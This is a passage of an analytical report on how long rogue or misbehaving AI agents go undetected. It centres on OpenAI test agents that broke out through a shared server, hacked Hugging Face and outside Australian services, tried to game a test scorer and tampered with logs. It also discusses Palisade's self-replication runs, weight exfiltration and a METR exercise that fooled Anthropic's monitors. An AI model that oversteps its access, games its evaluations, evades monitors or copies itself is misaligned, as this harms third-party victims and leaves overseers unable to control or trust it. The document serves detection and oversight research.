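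The alert could have reached someone sooner. Two summaries of the technical timeline agree that it did not get the priority it deserved, but they give different reasons. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system did combine them but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's list of repairs is consistent with either account, since a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on "any day of the week". The break-in started on a Saturday and ended on a Monday, so some of the 58 hours probably fell on a weekend.

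This was fast compared with human intrusions, since Mandiant's median time to detection for 2025 was 14 days, but it was still too slow to prevent much. According to noze, 44 per cent of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on the Saturday. By the time the staff cut the connection, the agents had copied four private code repositories and five datasets that appeared to hold test solutions.

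When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but not whose system it was. It suggested that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used a freely available one without restrictions. Apparently, no one had considered that the attack might have come from a developer's own test.

### What OpenAI saw between May and July

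On 8 May an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. It attacked Artifactory to get them, but failed. A few days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others began finding and answering such notes, using the server as a message board. Around 26 May, when agents first reached the Internet through Artifactory, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden connections. This was 46 days before the breach of Hugging Face. The agents kept using the board afterwards.

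On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access to it. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

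The responders had found the right source within about a day. But a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they, like the engineers at Natanz, had an innocent explanation, and it was partly true. To recognize the problem, they would have needed a clear distinction between attacks that were part of the test and attacks on the systems running it. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate.

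The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs of a takeover that had happened nine days earlier. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, fixed the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Schneier asks how the Hugging Face case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab. His question is about the law, but the outage is a closer parallel, because the worm was also noticed when it overloaded the machines it ran on.

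Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached an outside website through the rebuilt server, using a different flaw. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board at the time of the outage or did not see why it mattered. Its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The repair dealt with the way the agents had got in, but similar agents resumed similar tasks with the same reasons to look for another way.

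### The alert that led OpenAI to Hugging Face

The 19 July alert was about unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems from accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents, some of them running on a third model, were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure that day. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, and took control of the machine running Artifactory.

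On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI says it had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

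Hugging Face, a victim, found the intrusion first, as FireEye had in 2020. It had stopped the intrusion on its side six days before OpenAI's alert and announced it three days before the alert. OpenAI's statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026) is true only of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's identity systems on 19 July, the server name in Hugging Face's evidence would probably still have led investigators to OpenAI, but nobody can say how soon.

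OpenAI's delay depends on where the count begins.

| Starting point | Days until OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
|---|---|
| An agent writes its first file to Artifactory, 20 April | 91 |
| An agent uses a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token, 13 May | 68 |
| Agents first reach the Internet through Artifactory, 26 May | 55 |
| Agents become Artifactory's administrators, 26 June | 24 |
| Agents get out through the rebuilt server, 8 July | 12 |
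| Hugging Face's server reveals secrets, 11 July | 9 |

The figure of 91 days is too long, because writing a file was odd but harmless and the agents had valid credentials for it. For the intrusion at Hugging Face, nine days is the right figure. For the wider problem of agents acting outside OpenAI's control, 13 May is a better starting date, because an agent was already using someone else's credential on another company's service. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting its agents' use of Hugging Face accounts later that month with the July attack. But the behaviour was much the same, and responding to it in May might have prevented the attack.

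Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. The alert of 27 June is the strongest support for his view, because responders had by then seen agents using a shared server to move around the network, and the test kept running.

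OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the agents. It checked records of the incident with a reviewing model that it offers to customers, and the model flagged most of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI already knew that these records contained an attack. The experiment does not show how many false alarms the model would raise over millions of ordinary runs, and that number determines whether anyone acts on its alarms.

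### What the agents' records showed afterwards

Hugging Face reconstructed much of the intrusion from the agents' own logs. Its staff recovered some of these logs from the Modal customer's application while they were still fighting the intrusion. Part of the company's own records was unreadable at first because the agents had encrypted what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the analysts found the rest after working out the key.

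The commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help analyze the intrusion, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis then took hours instead of days. It had already noticed the intrusion by then, so the refusals delayed only the analysis.

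OpenAI had fuller records, including the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. It invited two outside groups to study these records. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research works on controlling such systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Up to 700 of them took part in the attack, according to ETN.

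Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but the records complicated that explanation. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Six weeks after the break-in, investigators agreed on who had done it but still disagreed about its purpose.

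The agents had also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says no attempt it found changed the logs its monitors see, and nearly all targeted the automatic scorer rather than human reviewers. If the agents had changed the monitors' logs, the dates in this case would be much less certain.

One agent refused to join the attack. It noted that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face and called this malicious, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. OpenAI's records therefore contained an accurate description of the attack, possibly before anyone at either company had worked it out. No person or program was checking the agents' reasoning for such remarks at the time. OpenAI has since said it will monitor this reasoning more widely.

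The outside review covers little of how OpenAI noticed the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, while the reviewers' report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude what the internal team saw in May and the alert of 19 July. For those dates the public has only OpenAI's account, supported by CrowdStrike, a security firm working on OpenAI's behalf.

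### Detected late, or disclosed late?

OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face intrusion, but it told Hugging Face on the day it made the link and told the public the next day. It acted differently after an intrusion in Australia.

On 18 June 2026, during a training run, an experimental OpenAI model got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on public health spending. According to Smartmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, the model had to find out how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin complaints. When it could not find the figure, it got into a non-public part of the service, ran commands, and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records.

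OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Detection took 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, and notification took the rest. On 28 September OpenAI apologised publicly and admitted that it should have shared its first findings sooner, so by its own account late detection does not explain the whole delay.

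It is unclear how OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. After the Hugging Face attack, the company was searching millions of old training and test records for misbehaviour, and it may have found the intrusion that way. On 28 July, 40 days after the intrusion, it had said that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large. Nobody had given this model a hacking task, so its behaviour lacked the kind of innocent explanation that had reassured the responders in June. But people also had less reason to watch a model that was looking up health statistics.

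On 4 October OpenAI added a fifth Australian institution to the list of those affected, the National Parks and Wildlife Service of New South Wales. A model had used altered queries to deduce details of a database there that was not meant to be public.

For intrusions by other companies' models, fewer dates are known.

| Case | Intrusion | Developer knew | Victim learned | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
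| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 13 July, by itself | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics service | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September (the government) | By 28 September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April 2026 | Not known | Not known | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Not known | Not known | September |

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during evaluations, in incidents going back to April. The earliest incident was disclosed between three and four months after it happened. Without the date Anthropic found out, this is only an upper limit on how long detection took. The same applies to the intrusions by Google's Gemini in May, which were publicly confirmed about four months later.

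One of Anthropic's cases includes a much shorter interval. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 was following setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent software package. The agent wrote a malicious package and published it in PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI removed it about an hour later, after it had run on 15 real systems. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from the scanner to enter a security company's infrastructure.

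If PyPI removed the package because someone had recognized it as malicious, recognition took about an hour. That would not mean anyone knew that an AI agent had written it during a test. Similarly, between 13 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was. A victim can remove the program or close the hole immediately, but only the developer can stop the test that keeps sending agents.

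### The espionage campaign that Anthropic caught

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known AI-assisted attack of that year, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. Anthropic had detected the activity itself in mid-September, about two months before the report. It has not given a firm start date for the campaign, so we cannot calculate how long the attack went unnoticed.

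Anthropic could see the instructions for every target because Claude runs on its servers, while each target could see only its own part of the attack. OpenAI had the same advantage in 2026 and also had its agents' written reasoning, yet a victim noticed the intrusion first. The most likely reason is that AI companies monitored their customers for misuse more closely than they monitored their own tests. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its misuse filters for ExploitGym, and the systems that review its commercial agents' actions were not running either.

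An AI provider's view of its users' activity does not guarantee that it will detect an intrusion. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an anonymous wiki and so a weak source, describes one person who used two companies' AI systems against nine Mexican government bodies for about seven weeks. Because the attacker split the work between two providers, each could see only part of it. The case became public in February 2026 because the security firm Gambit recovered the attacker's materials.

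Most of the 2026 intrusions began in tests or training runs, so the developer had a record of its agents' actions even when nobody had looked at it. OpenAI could still establish in August what a model had done to a government website on 18 June.

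## How far do these cases apply to a rogue AI?

OpenAI kept detailed records of its agents in the summer of 2026, and Hugging Face still noticed the break-in first. The older malware cases also suggest that a rogue AI could run for some time before anyone recognized it. The argument from malware to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. New malware often went unrecognized because the signs of it had ordinary explanations.
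2. A rogue AI would also produce signs that have ordinary explanations.
3. A rogue AI could therefore go unrecognized for a long time.

The first premise is true of many cases. Engineers at Natanz were used to broken centrifuges, and Fedora's packagers blamed a bug in XZ. But some programs produced almost no symptoms to explain. Most servers with SUNBURST did little more than look up an odd domain name, and the uploaded copy of fast16 did nothing. The well-known cases are well known partly because they took so long to discover, so they don't show how often new malware escapes notice. Slammer was also new, but network operators were blocking it within an hour.

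The best evidence for the second premise comes from an experiment by the research group Palisade, which had AI models break into test servers and install working copies of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The signs of such a copy include large file transfers, network scans, new programs for running a model, and unusual use of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models). Air and colleagues point out that large transfers and model servers are routine wherever people work with AI. They would look very strange on an accountant's computer, but that computer could not run the model. Most machines that can run it belong to people who have other reasons to run models.

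The argument shows that the discovery of a rogue AI could be delayed, but not that it would be, or for how long. It also assumes that people looking for a rogue AI would have no better evidence than people looking for malware had. Whether that is true depends a great deal on where the AI is running.

### What a rogue AI would share with older malware

In Palisade's tests, the agent found a flaw in a web application, used it to steal a user name and password, and logged in. The server's log would have shown an ordinary login. The SolarWinds intruders also moved around using valid logins, until FireEye asked an employee about a phone registered to the employee's account. An AI agent might prefer accounts that belong to programs, because there would be no employee to ask about suspicious activity.

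Several organizations would probably each hold part of the evidence. A cloud company would see a customer using GPUs, a victim would see logins, and the developer might have a record of what the model wrote. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep key information to themselves. This split caused trouble in July 2026, when Hugging Face had the traces of an intruder that was in OpenAI's possession.

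Defenders also tend to first assume an explanation they already know. Security experts first took Stuxnet for espionage, and Hugging Face first suspected that someone was misusing an AI model. A defender who catches a rogue AI will therefore most likely report a hacker. That counts as recognition, but the defender will look for a person, and may not think to ask which company could switch the model off or whether other copies exist.

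### The cost of running a model

The Morris worm could run on any suitable VAX at no extra cost, but a capable language model is much more expensive to host. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 over a 30-day month. A small firm would probably notice that on its next bill, while a company that rents thousands of GPUs might not. The smaller Qwen models cost $1 to $2 an hour.

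A rogue AI could also use computing power without installing anything. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key from it in March 2026 that let them use public AI models through its account. A rogue AI that did the same would leave its requests in the records of the company running the model.

An AI that paid its own bills would be harder to notice. If it earned or stole money and rented GPUs under a false identity, the cloud company would have a paying customer and no complaint to investigate. None of the malware in the earlier cases could do this. The nearest precedent is the North Korean IT workers who held real jobs under false names.

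The need for GPUs also limits how fast an AI can spread. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with a median detection time of 10 days for companies, which overstates the problem because that figure is the delay for a single victim rather than for the whole outbreak. If copies doubled every hour and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure per day, the discovery model gives a median delay of 13.5 hours, by which time there would be about 11,500 copies. Growth on that scale is unlikely at present, since Air and colleagues say that few servers on the open Internet have suitable GPUs, and an agent would also have to be able to break into them.

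### Changing behaviour and a recognizable style

Antivirus products looked for features that every copy of a program shared. Palisade's agents chose their own methods, so the copies had less in common, and a rule that caught one might miss the next. The agents moved the 119 gigabytes of model data with several tools, sometimes downloaded it from Hugging Face instead, and set up each copy with different file locations and startup scripts.

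An AI's choices still follow habits. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services built to record these habits. One decoy offers passwords and keys for industrial equipment, but a visitor must first write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo a change. Software then breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters and finds the known model whose writing is most similar. If the visitor also names its model and the name looks genuine, the software accepts it. This method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

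Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records whether and when the harness stops waiting. Combined with two similar tests, this method picked the correct harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs.

These decoys would have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which one. But they work only if an agent finds the decoy and engages with it. The software also compares the agent's writing only with samples from models in its database, so it would misidentify an unreleased model as one of those. Identifying the model also does not show whether a person told it to attack.

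### Reasoning that people can read, and weights that they cannot

Unlike the Morris worm, many AI systems write out their reasoning as they work. A defender who reads "I need to hide this file" in that reasoning does not have to infer the intention from a strange login. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on this reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it is likely to work.

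*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this advantage may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Models might also learn to do harder tasks while writing down less of their reasoning. In any case, only whoever runs the model sees the reasoning, unless an agent leaves its logs on a victim's server.

Once recognised, a rogue AI would probably be harder to understand than the Morris worm. Programmers at MIT and Berkeley analysed the worm's code in less than two days and could then be sure that it contained no delayed attack. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can translate them into a program that shows what the model will do next. Investigators who captured a copy could read its instructions and the code of its harness, and could run the model in a laboratory to observe its behaviour.

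But laboratory behaviour may mislead researchers. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried this on models it had told to underperform. The method worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger one doing a complex task.

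### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

A rogue AI could go unnoticed without copying itself, but late discovery would be more damaging if it had made copies. In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

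Meanwhile, AI models' scores rose on tests of the skills they would need to replicate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 tasks, including passing identity checks at a financial service and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

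The tasks were simplified, and UK AISI thinks that current models are unlikely to replicate under real conditions. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. Scores on separate steps overstate the models' ability to replicate, because a real attempt needs every step to work. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI says that passing every component test would not guarantee that a model could replicate.

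Palisade's experiment combined the steps in May 2026. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
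| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | Not given | 33% |

In another test, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy spread to Finland, and the next copy reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

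The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and stored a password where the agent could find it, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. The experiment shows that copying is possible, but the targets had no intrusion detection, so it doesn't show how long a copy would stay hidden.

An AI that could not copy its weights might train a successor on its own output. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows that small models can reproduce and evolve. Training a successor this way is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model, so it would have to copy its weights instead.

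There is less evidence that AI systems would try. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt by the end of 2025. METR found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, but they seem to have done so to score well on a test.

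The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that current systems lack the abilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, according to a third-party summary, AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Discovery could still be slow in less serious cases. OpenAI never fully lost control of the model that got into Australia's Medicare statistics service, but the company took at least six weeks to find out what the model had done.

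### Where the AI is running

The lessons from these malware cases differ for an AI on its developer's servers, a stolen copy, and a model that anyone can download. The table lists what could replace each clue that exposed the malware.

| Past clue | On the developer's servers | Stolen copy | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload (Morris worm) | Computing use that no project accounts for | GPU use or a bill that the machine's owner cannot explain | The same, unless the AI or its operator pays |
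| Crashes (Stuxnet) | Failures in shared systems | Failures at victims | Failures at victims |
| An employee who denies an action (FireEye) | Staff who did not start a job | Victims whose accounts it used | Victims whose accounts it used |
| A log compared with normal use (State Department) | Records of the model's actions and reasoning | Records of the theft; afterwards only victims' logs | Only victims' and cloud companies' logs |
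| A search through old files (fast16) | A search of past agent records | A search for the stolen weights | Of little use, since many people have the same file lawfully |

Developers have by far the best evidence about a model on their own servers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined this setting at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

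That finding is reassuring about what happens after somebody becomes suspicious, but it is weaker evidence about the discovery lag, because most of that lag usually passes before anyone investigates. OpenAI found its agents' link to Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but it had seen the first forbidden connections in May.

Automated monitors could start the investigation sooner if they work. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A current model would find it hard to disable or fool the monitors without writing its plan down.

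METR's evidence comes from an exercise that companies joined voluntarily and that any of them could have left without the public knowing. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support or that mattered little to its conclusions. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

The best chance of discovering a stolen copy early is during the theft. Moving 119 gigabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 16 minutes, so a developer would need an alarm that stops the transfer automatically. Reviewing logs the following week would reveal the theft too late to stop it. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after being trained on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without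 that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent.

After the theft, the developer would no longer see the model's reasoning, and the search would resemble an ordinary malware investigation. But only the developer could give other companies a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights, or samples of the model's writing for decoys like those of Pasquini and colleagues. The fingerprint is easy to defeat, because changing one number in the weights changes it, but the model's style would probably survive such a change. The developer could share either only if it knew about the theft and was willing to admit it.

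Nobody has a central record of how an openly released model is used. AISI notes that users can easily remove its trained-in refusals and turn off monitoring, and that nobody can patch the copies already in circulation. The model's file doesn't look suspicious, so cloud companies and victims would have to detect a rogue AI by its effects, as Stuxnet's victims did when their computers kept restarting.

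An open model is easier to study after someone catches it, because any researcher can download the same weights and test them. It may also be less capable, though AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. Abilities that developers can now watch for on their own servers may therefore soon appear in models that nobody monitors.

### Will AI make discovery faster or slower?

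People in the malware cases often lacked the time to follow up a signal. AI systems can help defenders by taking a first look at every alert, as one did at Hugging Face. They can also help make decoys. An AI model designed or refined all the decoys in *Say Shibboleth*, using simulated attacks and interviews with the attacking agents afterwards. When attackers learn to avoid a decoy, the same process can produce a new one.

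Agents have also been poor at hiding. METR found in early 2026 that they were noticeably worse at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering. This is consistent with the Hugging Face intrusion, where many clumsy, simultaneous attempts gave the intruders away.

This weakness may be temporary, which is a reason to expect longer delays. UK AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Attackers can also improve their methods. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that correctly identified decoy servers 19 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent once its instructions listed the signs of a decoy.

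A capable agent could also correct its mistakes before anyone investigated them. The XZ attacker took five days to remove the telltale errors. An AI agent that watched a victim's support tickets might need only minutes, and investigators would lose the kind of clue that exposed several of the older programs.

For now, the argument that a rogue AI would be discovered faster looks somewhat stronger for systems that defenders already monitor well, and weak elsewhere. Even that judgement depends heavily on the Hugging Face case. Noisy agents get caught first, so a quieter one that began in the same month might not yet be on record.

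Experiments could answer more of these questions than waiting for incidents. A company could release an agent in a realistic copy of its network, without telling its security staff when, and measure how long they took to recognize it. The start date would be certain, unlike in most of the malware cases. If researchers repeated the trial with each new generation of agents and defensive tools, falling detection times would support the optimists. Researchers would have to count any agent still undetected at the end of a trial as having lasted at least that long, or the average detection time would be too low.

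Monitors need a similar test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to measure how the effectiveness of automated monitors scales. Such a test should track the share of harmful actions that monitors catch at a fixed false-alarm rate as both monitors and agents improve. If that share falls, reading an agent's records will give less protection over time, even for developers who keep all of them.

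Real incidents can also help show how long agents go undetected, if investigators group them by the year they began. If companies are still discovering in 2028 agent intrusions that began in 2026, the short delays reported so far will have come only from agents that were easy to catch.
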